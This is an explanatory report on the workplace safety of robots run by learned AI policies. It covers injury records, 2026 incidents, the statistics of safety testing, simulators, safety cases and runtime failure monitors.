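Rivière and Denain rated autonomous robots on 14 tasks in February 2026, choosing the best available robot for each. Their scale has five steps, from early research to production deployment, which requires commercial use and proven economic value. Their ratings for industrial tasks were:

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Robots already work in warehouses, with reliability estimated at over 99% |
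| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Figure AI claimed 95% accuracy in an hour, about four times slower than a worker |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Significant limits in lab | Robots had used accessible ports but not worked inside a case |
| Inserting small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots were typically three to five times slower than people and did not show the skill on new objects |
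| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | One robot positioned planks while a person drove the screws |

The top rating is based largely on purpose-built machines rather than general robot models. Amazon's Vulcan picks items from storage pods in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to move it into place. Both machines do a narrow job in a space the warehouse operator can arrange to suit them. The estimate of over 99%, and possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists rather than published measurements.

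Rivière and Denain consider poor transfer a greater obstacle than low speed. Transfer is the ability to cope with new objects and places without extensive retraining. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work for 20 hours a day. Without transfer, a learned policy does only one job, as conventional automation does, so a factory has little reason to switch.

Several of the newer results would probably raise the ratings for individual tasks. Ultra's robots pack orders for paying customers, which goes beyond a laboratory demonstration, although packing differs somewhat from sorting packages. Xiaomi's nut station looks like a pilot deployment on an active production line, and it keeps up with the line. GEN-1 can put a phone into its case in 15.5 seconds, whereas Physical Intelligence's robots had averaged only about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included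 turning a key.

These results are stronger evidence of speed and reliability on chosen tasks than of transfer to new ones. Generalist collected new robot data for each task, and Xiaomi's success rate on its two new tasks was eight points lower than at the nut station. None of these trials showed a robot working inside a crowded computer case or building unfamiliar furniture, so they give no reason to change those ratings.

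### A poor score for industrial readiness

Kube and colleagues used publications on 324 robot foundation models to assess the models against a broader set of 149 criteria for factory use. The criteria cover task success, safety, response times, cooperation with people, and the cost of integrating a model with other equipment. Gemini Robotics 1.5, a predecessor of Google DeepMind's current model, scored highest but met only about 12% of the criteria. The next four models met about 11%.

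A language model, GPT-5.1, graded the papers because the survey required 48,276 separate decisions. It received one paper and one criterion at a time, with instructions to mark the criterion as unmet unless the paper clearly supported it. Kube and colleagues compared its decisions with an expert's for three papers. GPT-5.1 rejected 22.6% of the criteria that the expert considered met and accepted 1.9% of those the expert considered unmet.

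The second error rate is low, but it applies to most of the criteria because most were unmet. The published rates imply that GPT-5.1 accepted 32 criteria across the three papers and that the expert disagreed with 8 of them. Kube and colleagues describe their scores as cautious lower limits, but in this small check the expert accepted 31 criteria, almost the same total as GPT-5.1, so the scores were not noticeably too low overall. Individual decisions are less dependable than the totals, where the two kinds of error largely cancelled out.

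The score gives every criterion equal weight, although a factory could manage without some and would insist on others, so a score of 12% doesn't mean a model is 12% of the way to being usable. Ando suggests treating safety, security and a few other qualities as gates, so that a high score elsewhere can't make up for failing one. The survey also grades only what researchers published, and a company may have tested things that its paper leaves out.

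Only 3.4% of the papers met even one criterion for safety and compliance, compared with about 75% each for adaptability and benchmarking. One safety criterion requires protective reactions in real time. GPT-5.1 found relevant material in 81% of the papers but rated only one of the 324 models as meeting the criterion.

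## Who has been hurt, and what do the incident records show?

Conventional industrial robots account for nearly all the robot injuries on record. The main US studies of those injuries end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before generative models controlled robots in factories, so they can't show how dangerous robots that use these models are. They describe how workers come within reach of a moving robot, and learned policies could make some of those situations more common.

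### Injuries from conventional robots

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) receives employers' reports of amputations, lost eyes and injuries that put a worker in hospital. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

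The true number is higher. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same reports, explains that they cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, while the other 22 run their own systems.

Deaths are rarer. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 in 26 years. In 32 of them, according to the records, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety.

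At least 24 of the deaths, or 59%, happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Recorded maintenance deaths rose from 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period to 16 of 22 in the second. Some of that rise may come from better records, because the later accounts also named the type of robot much more often.

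Most injuries are far less serious. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, and in 85% of them the worker needed only medical treatment or was away from work for a week or less. "Robot-related" is a broad category here. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts, and another tenth were for slips, trips and falls. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power.

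Other countries' totals are hard to compare with these because each system counts different things. South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, and all but 14 were in manufacturing.

### Why people enter the cell

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an OSHA case from 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was fixed. The worker watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles, but stepped into one robot's area during the third. The robot came down and pushed the worker's head onto a jig, a device that holds parts in position, fatally injuring the worker.

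An 18-year-old died in a similar way on 2 December 2024, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*. He had entered the enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as intended. A coworker who didn't know he was still inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and nothing prevented it from restarting. Layne recommends shutting off all power and locking it off during such work, a procedure known as lockout. The person who goes in typically keeps the key, so nobody else can start the machine.

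Restarts like this are common in the accident data. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), a study from the University of Canterbury and the National University of Singapore, sorted 303 accident reports into seven patterns. Unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of the accidents. Sensor and communication errors became more frequent in the later years.

The problem is also decades old. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. Williams had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system was faulty, and a machine that was still running crushed him. In 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence at a Japanese plant to repair a robot. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but climbing over it did not.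 OSHA notes that many robot accidents occur during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment, when workers may be within the robot's reach.

Learned policies could bring workers within a robot's reach more often, because a robot that fails more often gives them more reasons to go in. Tommoro's best model needed about 26 resets an hour. If each one meant stepping within the robot's reach, someone would spend much of the shift inside the fence. Remote help like Ultra's avoids this when a person can fix the problem using the robot's own arms.

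Workers would also find it harder to judge when the robot is about to move. The 2018 accident happened after two harmless cycles, and a learned policy may not even repeat its path from one cycle to the next. A robot can also look switched off while it waits several seconds for its planner, as GR00T 2 did. The accident data are too old to test any of this, but an unreliable policy seems most likely to become dangerous by making workers enter the cell more often.

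### The restaurant robot and the kick

Two widely reported incidents with humanoid robots in 2026 provide little evidence about learned control, because one robot was apparently running a fixed routine and it is unclear what controlled the other.

The first happened at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. A dancing humanoid knocked dishes off a table and kept swinging its arms while three employees tried to hold it. In VnExpress' *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*, an employee says that someone accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode, that the robot was remote-controlled, and that it only spilled some sauces. According to The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos*, the cause was also a staff member pressing the wrong button.

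The restaurant chain gave a different cause, telling NBC News that the dance was pre-programmed and that the robot was too close to a table because a guest had asked to have it there, according to Particle.news' *Haidilao Says Viral Restaurant Robot Was Following Pre‑Programmed Routine After Plate‑Smashing Video*. Both explanations could be true. In either case, people chose the routine and the place, and the robot kept dancing without enough room. A trained network may have kept the robot balanced, but none of these accounts suggests that a generative model chose its movements.

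The incident nevertheless appears in a public database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under the title *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary describes "AI-powered service robots" that malfunctioned or were operated improperly. Including the case may be reasonable on that basis, but counting such entries as failures of learned control would give a misleading total.

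In the other, more worrying incident, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in mid-2026. The article doesn't say whether the kick injured the child or what controlled the robot. If an operator was steering it remotely, or it was running a fixed routine, the kick shows that a humanoid's leg is dangerous at close range, but not how a learned policy behaves near people.

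### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company fired him in September, days after his most direct and best-documented complaints.

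Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door and that executives played down his concerns, according to The Rundown. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Investors had valued Figure AI at $39 billion two months before he sued, Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired*.

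Figure AI denies the claims and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. These reports all date from the time of the filing, and it is unclear what has happened in court since, so none of the allegations can be treated as proved.

The reported allegations describe a dangerous machine and a poor response to warnings, but no injuries. If it happened as alleged, the refrigerator incident was what safety engineers call a near miss, an event that could have hurt someone but did not. Near misses are especially useful to study when injuries are rare, because there are more of them. But the public learned of this one only because an employee sued, and OSHA's severe injury reports would not include it.

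### No known serious injuries

According to Mint's article, humanoid makers said in mid-2026 that they knew of no deaths or serious injuries caused by the robots. None of the accident studies, news reports or court claims described above traces an injury to a generative model either. This is weak evidence that the robots are safe, mainly because they have spent little time near people.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes one of the larger factory deployments, about a dozen Kuavo humanoids that handle parts for the Chinese wheel-bearing maker ZhaoFeng. After a year they had run for around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts. At 35 to 40 seconds a part, that output takes about 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be roughly the total for all the robots. Each robot averaged about 80 hours in the year. Figure AI's robots ran for another 1,250 hours during eleven months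 at BMW.

A few thousand hours of operation can reveal little about a robot's risk of severely injuring someone, as rough arithmetic shows. Sanders and colleagues identified 77 accidents, or about ten a year. If, purely for illustration, these came from 200,000 conventional robots each running 4,000 hours a year, the rate would be one severe accident per 80 million robot-hours. A humanoid a thousand times as dangerous per hour would still run for 80,000 hours, on average, before it severely injured anyone.

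The number of hours that humanoids have run is growing quickly. City News Service expects Chinese shipments to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. The total may already be far greater than these two examples suggest, but shipment figures don't show how many robots are working or how close people are to them. Humanoids made by Agility, an American company, work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Their hours there provide evidence about the cage and the robots' reliability, but hardly any about what the robots would do beside a person.

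The makers also have an interest in the answer, and may not hear about every injury at a customer's site. An independent record would be better, but the official records are poorly suited to this question.

### What the records leave out

Official data could already include an injury caused by a generative model without anyone being able to find it. Layne explains that the US coding system for workplace deaths has no separate code for robots, so he searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless". Suresh and colleagues did the same in Ohio and found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each claim and judged that fewer than half involved a robot.

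NIOSH had already pointed out the missing codes in 2019, when Claims Journal (2019) reported on safety recommendations that followed two accidents involving a laser-guided forklift and a demolition robot, one of them fatal. Investigators in Washington state also search for robot injuries by keyword, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

A keyword search for "robot" can't identify accidents involving a VLA if the records don't mention it. Ohio's claims describe each accident in one to three sentences, and in a third of them Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot had power. An employer who reports a severe injury to OSHA has no specific duty to say what software was controlling the robot, and may not know. The factory may have bought the robot and the model from different companies, and an update may have changed the model since the robot arrived.

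Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed accounts, and Suresh and colleagues suggest adding the robot's model number. For a robot running a learned policy, the policy's version and a recording of its last inputs and commands would matter more. Two identical arms can run entirely different policies, and without the recording an investigator couldn't tell whether a movement came from the policy or an operator. Even with a video and several witnesses, for example, accounts of the restaurant incident disagree about why the robot hit the table.

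### Protections in use

Companies mostly protect people from these robots by keeping them apart, as Agility does with its cage and Amazon does with Vulcan. Door switches or sensors stop the robot when somebody enters its area, and lockout keeps it stopped.

Companies rely on supervision, sensors and gentler machines where people and robots share a space. The American company Cobot builds wheeled robots that move at walking speed and have a limited grip, which reduces the harm from a collision. Agility's newest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which also gives it less far to fall (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Supervision is common but can be slow. In Cupertino, an employee held a robot from behind while trying to open its control app, and all three people there had to duck to avoid its arms.

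Data on how well these protections work are scarce even for conventional robots. In Ohio, 150 claims involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one. These counts can't show how much safer cages are, because the number of robots of each kind in Ohio is unknown, and another 590 claims don't record whether there was a cage. Accident records also omit the times a fence kept someone away from a moving arm. The records for ten of the 41 deaths Layne counted mention a cell, cage or light curtain, but we can't tell how many deaths such safeguards prevented without knowing how many people worked around them.

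Most encouragingly, Ohio's claims were 51% lower at the end of the 20 years than at the start. Suresh and colleagues think newer safety standards may have contributed. Robot use grew greatly worldwide over much of that period, so the risk per robot probably fell. But the researchers could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. The data also omit most very large employers, which insure themselves, and the pandemic may have lowered the count for 2020.

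None of these figures covers a robot whose movements come from a generative model. Sanders and colleagues recommend collision avoidance that can detect individual hands and feet, because so many of the severe injuries are to fingers. This would be hard for any robot, and harder for one that works without a fence and has to reach into the same bin as a person.

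## How much testing would show that a robot is safe?

Robots with learned policies have worked too few hours for accident records to show how dangerous they are, so factories must rely mainly on tests done before a robot starts work. Those tests are usually short. Most studies of robot policies run only 20 to 40 trials on real hardware, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

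Suppose a robot packs 20 boxes without a mistake. If its true success rate is *s* and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a run is *s*<sup>20</sup>, which is 5% when *s* = 0.05<sup>1/20</sup> = 0.861. A robot with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect run, so 86% is the 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate. One failure in the 20 attempts would lower the bound to 78%.

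The same reasoning gives a simple rule for failure rates. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

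| Trials, all without failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

### Three million hours

The relevant measure for a safety function is dangerous failures per hour. If these failures occur at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of *T* hours without one is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>, which is 5% when *λT* is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the upper limit of PL d, would therefore take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 robot-years, or about three and a half years for 100 robots running day and night. PL e would take ten times as long. If one dangerous failure occurred during the PL d test, the total would rise to 4.7 million hours.

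Even a system that meets the limit could easily fail such a test. One that only just met it would have a 5% chance of running for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. Current deployments have run for far fewer hours. If Figure AI's 1,250 hours at BMW included no dangerous failures, they would show only that such failures happen less often than about once every 400 hours.

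Testers can save time by leaving out the hours when nothing relevant happens. If a model has to stop the arm whenever a person comes close, they only need to test those approaches. With ten approaches an hour, one failure in a million hours means one missed approach in ten million, so the test would need 30 million approaches without a miss. At one staged approach every ten seconds, one rig would take nine and a half years, and ten rigs could finish in about a year. The dummies or people in the test would have to move, dress and appear from behind objects as real workers do.

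### What starts the count again

These calculations assume that the failure rate stays constant, that test conditions match working conditions, and that nobody changes the software. Each assumption can easily fail. For example, 3,000 new robots running for 1,000 hours each would provide 3 million hours of testing, but none of it would show how the policy behaves with a gripper worn by five years of use.

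Because a model update changes the system under test, the hours before it strictly count only if somebody can show that the update did not affect the dangerous failures. An unchanged success rate would not show this, because new failures can appear while the rate stays the same, as happened when GR00T N1.5's camera turned slightly. A fleet of 100 robots that receives a new model every month collects about 72,000 hours per version, enough for an upper bound on the dangerous failure rate of about 40 times the PL d limit.

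Ando argues that a new prompt, map or skill library can also make earlier safety evidence out of date, and proposes testing each change for lost competence, altered timing and new dangers. A new site raises the same problem even if the software is unchanged, because the lighting and products will differ and the people walking past may behave differently.

### Toyota's blind trials

Even a modest claim about robot policies can take a lot of testing. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compared policies trained from scratch on a single task with robot foundation models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The comparison took 1,800 runs on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the policies ran in random order, and the operators did not know which one was in control.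 Before each run, the operator arranged the objects to match a reference picture on the screen.

Overall, the pretrained models did better after further training on a task, and they needed three to five times less data for it. The advantage was often too small to detect on individual tasks. In simulation, it was statistically clear on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under distribution shift.

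Each combination of task, policy and condition had 50 real runs or 200 simulated ones. If a policy succeeds in 25 of 50 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. With 100 successes in 200 runs, the range is 43% to 57%. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers, which use smaller samples, may be "measuring statistical noise". Its own ranges describe one trained copy of each model, and training again on the same data could produce a better or worse copy.

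Scoring mistakes also limit what a test can show. A second group of people rechecked about 27% of the team's real runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of the runs they checked. Mistakes at that rate matter little when comparing a policy that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time, but they would hide a failure rate of one in a thousand.

After the trials, the team found a bug in its pretraining code that had scaled some of the data wrongly. Because of the cost, it did not repeat the real trials but ran a smaller check in simulation. There, the corrected model performed about the same under normal conditions and better under distribution shift. Not repeating the trials was reasonable for a research paper, but a factory that fixed such a bug before delivery would have real-world evidence only for the version it had replaced.

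### Stopping a comparison early

Testers can often stop sooner when they only need to know which of two policies is better. In a conventional test, they choose the number of trials in advance and analyse the results once. If the result is unclear, they can't simply add trials and analyse the results again, because each extra analysis raises the chance of mistaking a lucky streak for a real difference.

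*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes STEP, a sequential test that allows for these repeated looks. The testers set a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false result, such as 5%. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the trials and calculates in advance which scores are decisive after each one. With a maximum of 50 trials and a 5% risk, each trial uses 0.1 percentage points. After every pair of runs, the testers look up the score and either stop or continue.

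In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each. STEP would have needed 19 to 23 runs of each to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of runs allowed. Policies with closer success rates take more runs to compare. Two VLAs that put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of attempts still could not be told apart after 100 runs each. Similarly, an update that lowered a policy's success rate by eight percentage points could go unnoticed in a test of 200 runs in total.

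### Objects that nobody tested

A bound can cover untested conditions if the testers choose their test conditions at random from a defined population. Suppose a warehouse handles 10,000 products and the testers draw 60 at random. If the robot handles all 60 correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of the catalogue it would mishandle is 4.9%. This bound depends on the number of products tested, not the number of runs. If the testers draw only 20 products and the robot completes 50 perfect runs with each, the sample size is 20 rather than 1,000, and the bound is 14%.

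Badithela and colleagues use this kind of sampling in SureSim, which combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. They run the policy on some objects both in reality and in simulation, and the average difference serves as a correction:

estimated performance = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired objects

For example, suppose a policy scores 90% in a large simulation. On the paired objects, it scores 85% in simulation and 70% in reality, so the correction is −15 points and the estimated real-world score is 75%. The confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in both the large-simulation score and the correction.

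With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations of a policy that picks up objects, SureSim narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. Matching that with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort. The saving was over 20% for π0, whose simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.59. In an easier version of π0's task, the correlation was about zero and simulation gave no benefit. Extra simulations can't remove the uncertainty in the correction, because the correction comes only from real trials. Even if simulation also saved a quarter of the effort of testing for rare failures, the test for PL d would take more than 2 million hours.

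The bound also holds only for the population the testers sampled. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to stand in for all the objects of interest, so their intervals don't apply to oily steel parts.

### Testing in generated video

SureSim used a physics simulator, which needs a three-dimensional model of every object. A newer kind of simulator is itself a generative model that takes a camera image and the policy's commands and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new commands, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

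Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that an early system of this kind preserved the relative ranking of policies but had difficulty generating realistic contact with objects. Later systems have come closer to real results. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, tested eight policies in 4,186 generated runs, starting from the first images of real trials on RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies. The policies' scores in these runs had a correlation of 0.989 with their RoboArena scores, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, but its test was easier because the video model received each run's full sequence of commands and the policies never had to react to a generated image. The policies in *DexTouch-WM* (2026) did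 have to react to generated images, and the average correlation was 0.844 for one version of the simulator and 0.646 for another, with only ten real runs per policy and task.

Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If three policies' true success rates are 50%, 60% and 70% and a simulator predicts 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. Errors in this direction are common. The simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) both made tasks look easier than they were. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), one reason is that video models sometimes show a robot completing the task after a failed grasp. Extra training reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although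 this was measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

Good agreement on known policies may also not carry over to a new one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or benefits from an error in the video model. All these figures measure task success, so they don't show whether a simulator predicts how often a robot will move dangerously.

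Generated video is more useful for finding dangers than for measuring how rare they are. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) edited hazards into camera images and let a policy act in the resulting video. When they told it to grab a red block quickly, the gripper touched a person's hand beside the block. It also closed a laptop when told to, even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team then recreated both scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. However, each video lasted only eight seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, so videos showing no unsafe behavior would be weak evidence that a policy is safe.

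### A safety case for a packing robot

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. It lists the hazards, states how the design controls each one, and gives evidence for every claim. That evidence includes calculations, inspections and physical limits as well as tests, so a safety case can support a claim of very low risk without millions of hours of operation.

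Here is an invented example for an arm that packs electronic goods at an open station, with a laser scanner that detects anyone who approaches:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits somebody who walks up to it | The arm stops before anyone can reach it | Calculated PFH of the scanner, controller and power switch; measured stopping distance at full speed and load |
| The arm restarts while a worker clears a jam | The arm has no power while anyone is within reach | Lockable power switch; spot checks that workers use it |
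| A product flies out of the gripper | Nothing that leaves the station can injure anyone | Weight limit for products; impact tests on the side panels |
| The gripper crushes a lithium battery, which catches fire | The policy never squeezes a battery hard enough to damage it | 1,000 packing trials without a damaged battery |

The last row is the weakest step because its claim is about the policy itself, and 1,000 trials show only that the policy damages fewer than about 0.3% of batteries. At one battery a minute, that could still be more than one damaged battery in an eight-hour shift. The evidence in the first three rows does not depend on what the policy does, although the second row depends on workers using the switch, and the accident records give reason to doubt that they will.

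### Failures outside the test set

More trials would strengthen the result in the fourth row only slowly. If one battery in 100,000 arrives in a position that makes the policy squeeze too hard, 1,000 trials have about a 1% chance of including it. If the dangerous situation never arises in the test room, perhaps because it involves a torn label and low evening sun, no number of trials there will reveal it. The confidence bound applies only to the population of conditions that the testers sampled.

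Engineers can respond by narrowing the claim. They could shade the windows and give the station its own lamps, so that the safety case no longer has to cover evening sun. They could also have a barcode reader reject every product that contains a battery. They would then need to show that no battery reaches the robot, rather than that the policy never crushes one, and a barcode reader is much easier to test than a VLA.

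Ando calls the full set of such limits a site envelope. It includes lighting, space, the number of people nearby, network quality and the limits of what the model can recognise. He proposes measuring how quickly a robot detects that it has left the envelope and how safely it then slows down, stops or hands over to a person.

This works well for limits that a simple device can check, but badly for limits that depend on how the model interprets a situation. If somebody drops a loose battery into a bag of cables, the barcode still identifies the contents as cables, and the policy may not recognise the battery either. A gripper too weak to damage a battery would still prevent the fire, because its force is limited whatever is in the bag.

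## Can a monitor detect a failure before it does harm?

Tests in advance can't cover every situation a robot will meet, so researchers are also developing runtime monitors, which track a policy in operation and raise an alarm when failure looks likely. In published tests, these monitors detect most failing runs, but often only after the failure has begun. They also raise alarms in runs that would have succeeded.

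A monitor can compare the current camera image with images from successful runs and treat a large difference as a warning. It can also compare the policy's successive action chunks, since a policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may well hit it. It can use the policy's internal features, which are the numbers the network computes between receiving an image and outputting a movement. The monitor can also be a second model that watches a video of the robot and judges whether the task is progressing.

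Each signal misses some failures. For example, a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images can miss a frozen camera, because the policy keeps receiving a familiar image even while the arm is pushing other objects around.

### Two monitors in parallel

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combined two of these signals in a system called Sentinel. Its first monitor looks for erratic movement:

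1. The policy outputs a chunk of, say, 16 movements. The robot carries out the first 8, and the policy then outputs a new chunk. The last 8 movements of the old chunk and the first 8 of the new one cover the same moments.
2. Each time, the policy generates a whole batch of possible chunks. The monitor measures the statistical distance between the old batch and the new one over the moments they share.
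3. The monitor adds this distance to a running total for the whole run.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor compares batches because single chunks can differ by chance. A policy that could pass an obstacle on either side may go left in one chunk and right in the next. But if half of each batch goes left, the distance between the batches is close to zero.

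The second monitor is a language model that accepts images. It receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and reports whether the robot is failing. It can catch a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but much too slow for an arm that is moving erratically. Sentinel stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm.

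According to Agia and colleagues, Sentinel detected 18% more failures than either monitor alone. The benefit depended on how the policy failed:

| Test | Failures caught by consistency monitor | Failures caught by video monitor | Failures caught by Sentinel | Sentinel's false alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated), mostly erratic failures | 99% | 77% | 100% | 13% |
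| Closing a box (simulated), mostly lack of progress | 65% | 88% | 96% | 14% |
| Covering an object (simulated), mostly lack of progress | 12% | 85% | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 80% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The last row comes from only ten failed and ten successful runs. The policies were diffusion policies, each trained for one task, rather than VLAs.

The video monitor's performance also varied greatly with the language model. GPT-4o gave false alarms in 9% of successful runs on the box task but in 95% on the covering task, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better. Newer models may be more consistent, but a factory would still have to test its chosen model on its own task.

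### Setting the threshold

Agia and colleagues set the consistency monitor's threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works for any distribution of scores. Suppose an engineer records the final scores of 99 successful runs, and a new successful run under the same conditions adds a 100th. Nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st (the smallest) to 100th, ignoring ties.

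The engineer now sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. The new score exceeds it only if it ranks 96th or higher among the 100:

P(false alarm) = P(rank is 96, 97, 98, 99 or 100) = 5/100 = 5%

For *M* calibration runs and a target false-alarm rate *δ*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*) rounded up. Here *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The running total never falls, so a run that ends below the threshold has never crossed it. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies to the whole run rather than to each moment.

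A new successful run is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of ever triggering an alarm, provided that it is independent of the calibration runs and comes from the same distribution. This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have recorded. With one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate will usually be between 2% and 9%.

A 5% guarantee also needs at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer runs *k* is larger than *M*. The real chair task had only ten. Even a threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only a rate of one in eleven, or about 9%.

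The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

### When conditions differ from calibration

If the lighting changes or somebody knocks the camera, the new run no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Its score is then not equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs, so the 5% figure is no longer guaranteed.

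In the simulated box task, Agia and colleagues also tried three monitors that measured only how unfamiliar the images were. These gave false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful runs under familiar conditions, but in every successful run when the boxes had different sizes. The false-alarm rate of Sentinel's consistency monitor rose only from 6% to 7%, although the theory did not guarantee that either.

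A change in conditions can also make failures harder to detect, as with the frozen camera. The engineer can't tell in advance which way the monitor will err. Policies fail most when conditions have changed, which is also when a dependable alarm would be most useful.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once, as FIPER does in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025). One sign is an unfamiliar input, which FIPER detects with two small networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained on inputs from successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. A larger difference between their outputs indicates a less familiar input.

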